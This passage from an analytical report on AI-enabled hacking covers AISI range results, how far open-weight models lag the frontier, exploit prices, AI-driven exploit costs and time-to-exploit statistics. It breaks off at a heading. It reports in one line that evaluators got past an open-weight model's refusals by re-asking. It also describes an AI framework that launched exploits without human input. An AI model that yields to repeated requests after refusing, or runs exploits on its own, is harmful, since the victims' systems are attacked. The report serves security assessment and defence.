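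Most likely, ability rose fast between these two models, and the rise looked like a single jump because the range counts only complete successes. This is an inference from tests that differ in many ways, and results for other developers' models could overturn it. The distinction matters little to people who plan their defences around published tests, because they saw that no tested model could break a hardened network, and then that two models broke it every time.

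Once every run succeeds, further progress can show up in time and cost but not in the completion rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed every run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and median cost were each more than 60% lower.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For attackers who want a model without safeguards, the lag between frontier and open-weight models matters as much as progress at the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

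AISI got these figures by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows the same pattern more strongly. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

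AISI is less confident in the comparison on ranges because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. An attacker could help with the second problem by supervising the model or writing better supporting software. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate the open-weight models' abilities, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

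Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in mid-July, with its weights due by the end of the month. How far it trailed the leading American models depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after the first closed models did. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading American models turned about 20 of the flaws into exploits that could run the attacker's own code, while Kimi K3 turned none. It still scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be out of reach.

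Estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months. By that estimate, the best open-weight models in October would be about as capable in cybersecurity as closed models were in March or April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were arriving.

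When open-weight models' lag behind the closed frontier shrinks, the ability available to attackers grows faster than the frontier. If the lag fell from eight months to five and a half (the midpoints of AISI's two ranges) over about 13 months, open-weight models covered 15 and a half months of frontier progress during that time, improving about a fifth faster than closed models. This rate can't be projected forward with any confidence, because October's estimate is at the long end of AISI's range.

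A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. While horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, a model seven months behind had a horizon a little over a third as long as the leader's. When the frontier advances suddenly, as it did in April, a seven-month lag means a much wider gap. AISI cautions that its figures can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April gains. But if they stayed no more than seven months behind, then by about June 2027 anyone could download a model able to finish Zero Energy.

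## What exploit prices and costs show

Governments and criminals pay for exploits, so a model that suddenly made them easy to produce might change exploit prices before attacks did more damage. Published prices show no sudden change, but the most recent reliable ones date from spring 2026, too early to reflect the year's stronger models. Researchers have directly measured the cost of finding flaws with AI, and it has fallen steeply.

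### Who buys exploits, and what they pay for

Brokers buy exploits from the people who write them and resell them, mostly to governments. Governments also buy directly or through contractors. Spyware vendors build exploits into phone-surveillance products and spread the cost over many customers. Criminals trade exploits on underground forums. Software makers run bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report flaws so that the makers can fix them.

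These buyers pay for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes between the flaw itself, a working technique that uses it, a full chain of exploits that reaches the attacker's goal, and access to a victim. Many customers care only about access. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and a stolen password would have served its clients as well as a zero-day. The price of such substitutes limits what a buyer will pay for an exploit.

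Labour is only part of an exploit's price. Buyers pay more for an exploit that works reliably, because a failed attempt can alert the victim, and more for one that few other people have. In 2024 a forum seller asked about $30,000 for a Fortinet firewall exploit, or twice that for exclusive rights, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). The price also depends on how long the exploit is expected to work, since a patch can make it useless overnight. Even if the flaw isn't patched, routine updates can stop an exploit working. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. At that rate, maintenance would exceed the purchase price in about three years.

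Prices also depend heavily on the buyer. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit to US government agencies. One offered $10,000, and another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. The second agency eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

Sellers also need a reputation, because a buyer can't inspect an exploit without learning the secret. One former broker described deals in which the buyer paid nothing in advance, part of the price after about two weeks of testing, and the rest over several months. According to Ellis, the best-paying customers deal only with suppliers they already trust. A newcomer who used AI to write excellent exploits might therefore struggle to sell them at the top price.

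### The baseline before AI

The fullest data on how long exploits last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart (2017) for the research organisation RAND. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. For 127 of these, they could estimate how long the underlying flaw stayed secret. The average was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). About a quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

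To measure rediscovery, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks a stockpile of exploits once a year and discards those whose flaws have become public. Other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. An average exploit life of 6.9 years would suggest a higher yearly figure, about 13% if the risk of disclosure were constant. Part of the difference may come from the larger stockpile used for the 5.7% figure, which includes exploits whose status was unclear. Neither the 5.7% nor the 40% counts flaws that rivals found and kept secret.

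BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a flaw. They finished 71% within a month, but one took 955 days. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding the flaw usually took about another month. At a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, the labour came to about $30,000 per exploit, not counting searches that found nothing. Most exploits for government customers sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Labour therefore made up a tenth to three-fifths of the price.

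AI could save much of that labour, but it could also make an exploit less valuable by helping others find the same flaw. The table starts from RAND's figure for the average life of an exploit and assumes a constant risk of discovery.

| Risk of discovery | Average life | Public within a year | Expected use in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's data | 6.9 years | 13% | 11 months |
| 3 times as high | 2.3 years | 35% | 10 months |
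| 10 times as high | 8 months | 77% | 6 months |

A tenfold rise in risk cuts an exploit's average life by 90%, but a buyer who needs access for only one year loses less than half of the expected use. Many buyers may need only a year. One development team told RAND that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months. Rediscovery could therefore become much more common while prices fell only moderately.

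People in the exploit trade think exploits already stop working sooner than they used to. Ellis believes that RAND's figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit would last in 2026. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, proposes the name "half-day" for an exploit that uses a flaw still unknown to the product's maker, but that buyers should expect to be short-lived because AI models examine the product so closely. She also warns that using someone else's AI tool to find a flaw may reveal it to others.

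Data from criminal forums don't yet confirm a change. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied offers of zero-day exploits from January to October 2026 and found that 77% of the flaws had no public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). If sellers posted their offers evenly over the ten months, the average offer was about five months old at the end. At the average exploit life RAND found, only 6% of flaws would become public in five months, compared with 23% in this study. But exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, and at that rate about 26% would become public in the same time. The forum figure is therefore close to what we would expect from pre-AI data on traded exploits, although some of the flaws that sellers advertise may not exist.

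### Published prices

Brokers kept their prices secret until November 2015, when Zerodium published a list of what it would pay, as Paganini (2015) reported in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. The table tracks prices for similar targets through later lists. The Zerodium prices come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, and the last column comes from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. AI agents compiled *Confirmed Historical Prices*, so individual entries may be wrong, but its main figures agree with the lists in *Edge Under Siege*.

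| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million (desktop), $2–3 million (mobile) |
| Word or Excel | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The top price for an iPhone exploit chain rose 14-fold between 2015 and 2024, or by roughly a third each year. Some of the increase comes from changes in the price lists' requirements, such as whether the victim has to click on anything. ForkLog attributes the rise to competition from richer brokers and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened exploits' lives and raised brokers' risks.

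In April 2026, Crowdfense still listed the prices for phone exploits that it had set by 2024, with no sign of a reaction to the models of 2025 and early 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out that same month, so these prices can't show how the market reacted to them or to anything later.

List prices would be weak evidence even if they were current, because they show what brokers offer rather than what sellers receive. The head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker then offering $20 million for a phone exploit chain, suggested that his rivals probably paid more than their outdated lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. *Confirmed Historical Prices* puts actual payments at 30–70% of the advertised maximum. In one well-documented sale, Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, sold Operation Zero eight stolen exploits for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. That is less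 than 1% of the $20 million offer, but that offer was for a complete chain, and someone selling stolen exploits is in a poor position to bargain.

Forum prices are even harder to interpret. In April 2026 a seller offered exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit chain for $17,000, about one four-hundredth of Crowdfense's top price, according to dbugs' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The exploit probably didn't work as described, since a broker would have paid far more for a genuine one, so the low price probably doesn't mean that the market had collapsed.

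The effect of cheaper labour would be easier to see in the prices of exploits for firewalls and routers. Crowdfense lists $100,000 for a Cisco or Fortinet exploit and $50,000 for one that works on a common home router. TrendAI considers exploits for these devices underpriced for the access they give. RAND's figure of $30,000 for labour is a large part of these prices but less than 1% of the price of an iPhone chain.

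### Bug bounties and the flood of reports

Bounties for the hardest targets had also been rising. RAND put Apple's top reward at $200,000 in 2016, and Ellis put it at $2 million in 2025. Apple evidently did not expect iPhone exploit chains to become plentiful.

The change in 2026 was in the number of reports. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme after a surge of automated submissions, many of which it said were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It had complained in March about AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist or hardly mattered.

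The pause is weak evidence that real flaws have become easier to find, because false reports have also become easier to produce and somebody still has to check them. For example, if each report cost $200 to check, a fall in the share of valid reports from one in five to one in fifty would raise the cost of checking from $1,000 to $10,000 per real flaw. A company might then close its programme or cut its rewards even if real flaws were no easier to find.

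### What it costs to make an exploit with AI

The cost of an exploit must include failed attempts, so if few attempts succeed, an exploit can be expensive even when each attempt is cheap. The success rate depends greatly on whether the attacker already knows about the flaw, as the models in ExploitGym do. An attacker who wants a zero-day must first search code that may contain nothing useful, and most searches fail.

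Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured both steps together on blockchain programs in 2025. An agent running GPT-5 searched 2,849 programs with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 each, and produced two working exploits. The search cost $3,476 in total, or about $1,738 per exploit, and nearly all of the total was spent on the 2,847 searches that produced no exploit. In simulation, the two exploits earned $3,694, slightly more than the search cost.

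The most striking recent figure leaves out those searches. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested whether seven public models could find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The best model available at first spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The cost fell tenfold in two months, but Xint already knew that the flaw was there. An attacker who had to run 1,000 such searches to find one such flaw would pay $4,240 at the September price, plus the cost of turning the flaw into an exploit.

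AI has shortened that later work too. In October the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build, in six days, a chain of three Chrome flaws that could run code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). RAND's figures imply that finding and exploiting a single flaw takes about seven weeks. At RAND's rate of about $800 a day, six days of one expert's time would cost less than $5,000, compared with the $250,000 in The Hacker News' headline and the $1.5 million on Crowdfense's list. The comparison leaves out the model's fees and the size of XBOW's team, but even a team of ten would have cost less than $50,000, a fifth of the lower price.

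XBOW's staff are specialists, and Ellis argues that AI helps experts more than amateurs on the best-protected products. Computing costs are unlikely to hold amateurs back for long, since breaking into Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of only $168. But an amateur may still lack the judgement to choose a promising target, recognise a false result and keep the exploit working.

### Who used zero-days before 2026

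Cheaper exploits should eventually reach groups that couldn't previously afford them. Google's yearly zero-day counts provide a baseline, although *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) links only some of the zero-days to a particular kind of user.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days detected | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Linked to Chinese state espionage | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
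| Linked to criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For the first time in its records, Google attributed more of the year's zero-days in 2025 to spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups. Access to such exploits had therefore begun to spread well before the models of 2026, because governments that couldn't write them could buy a product that contained them. Google linked five zero-days from 2024 to North Korean groups, but none from 2025.

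The criminal total almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, but it had been higher in 2023. With numbers this small, one busy group can change the trend, and zero-days linked to the extortion group FIN11 appear in four of the last five years. Longer exploit chains also inflate the counts, because a single attack on a well-protected phone may now use three or more flaws. The overall total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. AI could double the criminals' share without taking the overall total outside that range, so the breakdown by user is more informative.

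### Which price pattern would indicate a crossing

When exploits become cheaper to make, their price falls only if more sellers can reach the same buyers. If trusted suppliers use AI to work faster but there are still few of them, they can keep the savings as profit. Prices may also stay up because demand grows or because better-protected products require more flaws in each exploit chain. Price alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but combining it with a count of exploits in use can narrow them down.

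| Price | Exploits in use | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rise | Exploits have become cheaper to make |
| Falls | Fall | Buyers want fewer, perhaps because passwords are easier to steal |
| Rises | Rise | Demand has grown |
| Rises | Fall | Products have become harder to attack |

Advertised exploit prices rose between 2015 and 2024, and Google has counted more zero-days each year since 2021 than in earlier years. Together, these trends suggest growing demand, which fits the expansion of spyware vendors.

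Shorter exploit lifetimes complicate the comparison because buyers need replacements more often. An exploit that costs $1 million and lasts 6.9 years provides access for about $145,000 a year. If the average lifetime fell to eight months and the price halved, the same access would cost about $750,000 a year, roughly five times as much. The price per month of working access is therefore a better measure for finding a threshold than the price per exploit.

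The clearest sign of a crossing would be a sharp fall in exploit prices across many products within weeks of a model's release, together with more zero-day attacks by ordinary criminals. The change would probably appear first in cheap exploits for firewalls, routers and website plug-ins. WordPress, mainly through its plug-ins, already accounted for 15% of the offers in BI.ZONE's study (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). The evidence would have to come from completed sales, because brokers can leave old price lists online for years.

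A collapse in zero-day prices could increase the damage from attacks. Someone who uses a zero-day against thousands of victims soon exposes it and can no longer sell it. If it would sell for $250,000, they have a strong reason to sell it to a single discreet buyer instead, and they lose that reason if the price falls to $5,000.

Attackers who make their own exploits could also cross the threshold without any change in the market. *Confirmed Historical Prices* found no confirmed purchase by Iran or North Korea, two of the most active state attackers. For attackers who can make exploits with AI, the break-even point depends on the market price or the cost of making the exploit, whichever is lower. Once making one is cheaper, defenders can no longer infer the cost of an attack from published prices.

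## What time-to-exploit figures show

Exploit prices are mostly secret, but security companies regularly publish figures on how soon attackers use new flaws. The average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025. Taken literally, this means that the average attack now starts a week before the patch comes out. Most of the fall came before AI models could write useful exploits, and part of it may come from the way the average works, although the drop below zero looks like a threshold that attackers have already crossed.

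### The main series

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, measures time-to-exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives means of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. The mean fell to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

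VulnCheck measures time-to-exploit from the date a flaw's CVE record appears. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, uses that date as a proxy for when defenders learn about the flaw. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

The security company Rapid7 found a much shorter gap between disclosure and attack, averaging three days in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). At the other extreme, *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a median of 242 days from publication to a listing in CISA's KEV catalogue.

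Zero Day Clock, a public website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, showed the steepest fall in time-to-exploit. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quotes the site's medians of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. By March 2026, the site showed a drop from 2.3 years to 1.6 days.

| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure | Flaws counted | Zero-days |
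|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Mean, −7 days (2025) | Exploited flaws | Negative delays |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median, 80 days (first half of 2026) | All flaws first known to be exploited in the period, however old | Included |
| Rapid7 | Public disclosure | Exploitation | "Average", 3 days (third quarter of 2026) | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Unclear |
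| Heaton | CVE publication | Listing in CISA's KEV | Median, 242 days (all years) | 1,732 flaws in CISA's KEV | Included |
| Zero Day Clock (early method) | Publication in the US National Vulnerability Database | Earliest date in any exploit source | 1.6 days (early 2026) | About 3,500 pairs of a CVE and an exploit | Zero in medians |

### Why the figures disagree

The starting date can change the measured time to exploit, even for a single flaw. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Counting from the CVE record would start about 16 years late.

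Trackers' end dates vary too. Jericho noticed that Zero Day Clock described its measure in one place as the time until confirmed exploitation and in another as the time until an exploit became available. An available exploit may not work, and attackers may never use it. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025, covering 16.5% more flaws than a year earlier. Much of that growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did nothing or was misleading. If the measured time ends when the first code is published, a useless AI-written script would count as a faster attack.

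CISA can also list a flaw in KEV long after the first attack. The catalogue dates from 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 has a delay of at least six years in Heaton's data, even if attackers used it immediately. This inflates the share of flaws with a delay of more than a year, which is 45%.

The largest differences probably come from which flaws each company counts. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only just started to use, while Rapid7 concentrates on new and serious ones. Rapid7 also reports an average of three days and 71% of exploitation in the first week after disclosure, which are hard to reconcile if they describe the same flaws. For the mean to be three days, the other 29% could average at most about ten days, even though each took at least a week. Either very few attacks came much later than that, or the calculation counts exploitation before disclosure as a negative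 delay, or the "average" is a median.

Another weakness of comparisons with 2018 is that hardly anyone was systematically recording exploitation then. Jericho thinks the early part of Zero Day Clock's curve reflects this gap in the data more than a change in attackers' behaviour. He has an interest in the argument because he works on VulnDB, a competing commercial database, but the two sources do differ widely. For 2024, Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89.

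### How an average can turn negative

Suppose that attackers use 30% of flaws 60 days before the patch and 70% of them 15 days after it. The mean delay is

0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 15 = −7.5 days

The median is plus 15 days, and an owner who installed every patch within two weeks would avoid 70% of the attacks. Anyone who saw only this mean might wrongly conclude that patches usually come too late.

The mean can also fall without anyone attacking faster, if zero-days make up a larger share of exploited vulnerabilities. In Mandiant's data, that share rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, while the mean fell by 27 days. If zero-day attacks began 30 days before the patch in both periods, attacks on n-days must have begun about 133 days after the patch to produce the earlier mean of 32 days. With those two delays unchanged, the larger share of zero-days would by itself lower the mean to 19 days,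 accounting for almost half the fall. If zero-day attacks began anywhere from 10 to 60 days before the patch, the larger share would explain between a third and 70% of the fall.

Mandiant attributed the drop partly to this change in mix and partly to attackers using n-days sooner, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 12% of the n-days from 2023 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. They took longer than six months to exploit only two of the 41, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years.

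Means are also sensitive to a few extreme cases. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* notes that Mandiant reached its five-day figure for 2023 after adjusting the data. Such choices can change the mean considerably. In a hypothetical set of 123 flaws with an average delay of five days, adding 15 flaws with an average delay of 200 days would raise the mean to 26 days.

### Late attacks that have not happened yet

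The average delay before exploitation for this year's flaws includes only short delays, because flaws that take longer to exploit have not been exploited yet. The table assumes that every flaw will eventually be exploited, that delays follow an exponential distribution, and that the true mean is 200 days.

| Time since publication | Share of attacks seen so far | Average delay among those |
|---|---|---|
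| 90 days | 36% | 42 days |
| 180 days | 59% | 77 days |
| 1 year | 84% | 130 days |
| 3 years | Over 99% | 195 days |

Someone who compared three-year-old flaws with three-month-old ones would see the average delay fall from 195 days to 42, although nothing had changed.

When the data include zero-days, this bias can turn a positive mean negative. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing, accepts that the bias exists but argues that it can only pull a figure towards zero, not below it. As a counterexample, suppose that 30% of flaws are zero-days, which attackers exploit 60 days before the patch, and that the rest follow the exponential pattern above. The true mean is 122 days. Ninety days after the patch, all the zero-days have appeared in the data but only 36% of the other attacks have, so the visible mean is −13 days. StackHawk also points out that Zero Day Clock removes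 the most extreme values before averaging, but in this example removing the top and bottom tenth lowers the mean further, to about −19 days.

The bias probably explains little of Mandiant's figure for 2023, because the analysis came out in October 2024, when even flaws disclosed in December 2023 had been public for about ten months. The bias could have a larger effect on an early estimate for the most recent year.

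Comparing flaws at the same age solves the problem. Zero Day Clock now does this in a chart of attack rates by severity, which tracks each year's flaws for their first 90 days. Because the cutoff is the same for every year, the chart can show whether early attacks have become more common.

VulnCheck avoids the bias differently, by grouping flaws according to when evidence of an attack appeared. But its median falls if the number of new flaws grows, because attackers have more young flaws to choose from. If the true mean delay were 200 days and disclosures kept doubling every seven months, the average age of flaws at their first attack would eventually settle at about 121 days, even if attackers were no faster. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August 2026. The effect on VulnCheck's figures up to June was probably much smaller, since the growth was recent and attackers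 ignored most of the new flaws.

### Flaws that nobody attacks

All these averages leave out flaws with no known attack, and most flaws have none. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google had seen attackers use only one in 431 (0.23%) of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives a higher ratio of 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. It is higher partly because VulnCheck divides all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the number of new CVE records. Zero Day Clock finds that attackers use only about 2.7% of even the flaws rated critical within 90 days of publication.

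Average time-to-exploit can therefore rise even as harm grows. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws this year, after five days on average. Next year they exploit another 100 just as quickly, but AI also makes it worthwhile to attack 200 more, which take 30 days on average because they are less attractive or harder to exploit. The overall average rises from 5 days to almost 22, which looks like an improvement even though the number of exploited flaws has tripled.

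Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for handling waits that haven't ended. Cyentia, which studies security data, applies it to patching by counting both the flaws that owners have fixed and those still open at each age. Exploitation is harder to analyse this way because most flaws will probably never be attacked. A useful report would separate the share of new flaws that attackers use within a fixed period from the delay among those they do use.

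### What a shorter delay does to exposure

The delay matters to defenders because it determines how many systems are still unpatched when attacks begin. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for others. The data, from February 2026, cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years, so they can't show whether owners have begun to patch faster since the stronger models appeared.

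If patching is exponential and half of systems have the patch after m days, the share still open t days after the patch is

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

The table applies this formula to three patching speeds, with half of systems patched within a week, 43 days (about twice as fast as Moody's figure), or 87 days.

| First attack after the patch | Still open if m = 7 | If m = 43 | If m = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
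| 63 days | 0.2% | 36% | 61% |
| 32 days | 4% | 60% | 77% |
| 15 days | 23% | 79% | 89% |
| 5 days | 61% | 92% | 96% |
| 0 days or earlier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With m = 43, the fall in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit from 63 days to 5 raises the share of open systems about 2.5-fold, or a little over 20% a year over the four or five years it took. Exposure rises most for owners who patch quickly. When attacks started after two months, these owners had already patched almost all of their systems, but now more than half are still open when attacks start. Owners who patch slowly were already exposed, so faster attacks change less for them.

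The true rise was probably smaller, because individual delays vary around the average. If attackers began exploiting half of the flaws behind a 63-day mean on the day of the patch and the other half 126 days later, the average share of open systems would have been 57%, not 36%. Real patching also comes in bursts, for example after monthly maintenance, so the share of open systems would fall less evenly than in the formula.

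The average time a system is open to attack rises smoothly as the delay falls past zero, with no jump or bend. The share of open systems can't rise above 100%, but an earlier attack still gives attackers more time. With m = 43, the average system is open to attack for about 22 days if attacks start at day 63, 57 days if they start at day 5, 62 days if they start with the patch, and 69 days if they start a week before it. Moving the first attack one day earlier adds almost a full day of exposure if attacks start just after the patch, and exactly one day if they start before it.

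Defences do change at that point, though. An owner who learns of a zero-day attack before a patch exists can disconnect the system or block suspicious traffic, but can't install a fix. Faster patching helps against attacks that start after the patch is released, but can only shorten those that started earlier.

These calculations also suggest that faster attacks alone are unlikely to cause a future jump in damage. If attacks already start at day 5, immediate attacks would raise the share of open systems from 92% to 100% at m = 43, and from 61% to 100% at m = 7. A much larger increase in damage would require attackers to use many more flaws or reach far more of the open systems.

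### Turning patches and rumours into exploits

AI could plausibly speed up attacks most when someone has already done part of the work by publishing a patch or a demonstration of the flaw. Google's September 2026 update contains indirect evidence that attackers are using such clues more. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days rose from about 2.5 to 7, nearly a threefold increase.

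Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches, announcements and demonstration code than to search for new zero-days. Its main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent found. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. This shows that attackers valued a flaw found by AI, but they could have moved this quickly without using AI themselves. They were also slower than the attackers who used React2Shell within hours in December 2025.

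More direct evidence came in November. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Attackers can therefore automate the whole path from a known flaw to an attack. One framework doesn't show how common such attacks are, and Google announced the finding in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes the company's AI defence product.

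Attackers may not even need a patch to find an exploit. The programmer quoted by Schneier found one from a rough idea of the problem. According to a comment under the post, he is a Cambridge professor who maintains the compiler for the OCaml programming language, and he was using Claude and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so attackers trying the same thing wouldn't necessarily need access to a restricted one. But he is one expert working on software he knows well, and someone less familiar with it might fail with the same hint.

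According to the programmer Simon Willison, the professor also said that such rapid discovery appears incompatible with how open-source projects keep flaws secret while preparing a fix. Developers usually discuss the problem among themselves and may publish a change before users can install it. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, anyone warned early could leak it. As the comment summarises them, the professor's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having network providers block attacks on a flaw until users have the patch.

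Rumours also complicate the statistics, because an attack that starts from a leaked hint still counts as a zero-day if it happens before the patch is released. A rise in zero-days could therefore reflect leaks from the repair process rather than greater skill at searching code from scratch.

### How much of the change comes from AI

Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024. In AISI's tests, no model completed an expert-level hacking puzzle until April 2025. AI may have helped attackers with smaller tasks before then, but it can't be the main cause of the long decline. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant doesn't consider even 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

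Attackers also got faster by organising their work better. When one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion, the median time before the second group takes over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Such an arrangement can shorten the time this much without any new AI ability.

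The 2026 data are more useful for isolating AI's effect because they cover the months when much stronger models appeared. The median delay in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days to 80, which seems to show a sharp acceleration, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also breaks the delays down.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
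| By the day of CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The share of flaws under attack within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old, so the drop is weak evidence of how fast attackers respond to a new disclosure.

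Within the first month, however, attacks shifted later. The number of flaws first attacked on or before publication day fell slightly, from about 21 to 19 a month, while the number first attacked 1–31 days after publication rose from about 7 to 12 or 13. This increase is too large to be chance and agrees with Google's finding that n-days account for most of the growth. We would expect this pattern if AI were helping attackers exploit flaws soon after disclosure, but more disclosures and better detection could also produce it, and neither dataset records whether the attackers used AI.

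Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter. The true share may be higher, because investigators often can't tell who or what wrote an exploit. Still, Rapid7's Christiaan Beek distinguishes an explosion in AI-driven vulnerability discovery from an explosion in exploitation, which he says hasn't happened.

If AI mainly speeds up attacks on n-days, Mandiant's average could rise. Suppose that in 2025 zero-day attacks began 18.5 days before the patch and n-day attacks began 30 days after it. With Google's proportions of zero-days and n-days for that year, the mean is minus 7 days. If n-day attacks then start after 15 days and become as common as Google found in 2026, the mean rises to about minus 5.5 days. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that attackers had slowed down slightly, even though they had exploited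 nearly three times as many n-days and started those attacks in half the time.

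## Whether recorded attacks have jumped

By December 2026, one attacker's AI agents had broken into hundreds of organisations in a single campaign, and Britain's NCSC had reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It is still unclear whether total damage has jumped. The rise is too recent to appear in most yearly statistics, and a count of AI-assisted attacks can grow even if attackers do no more harm than before.

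### The first cases

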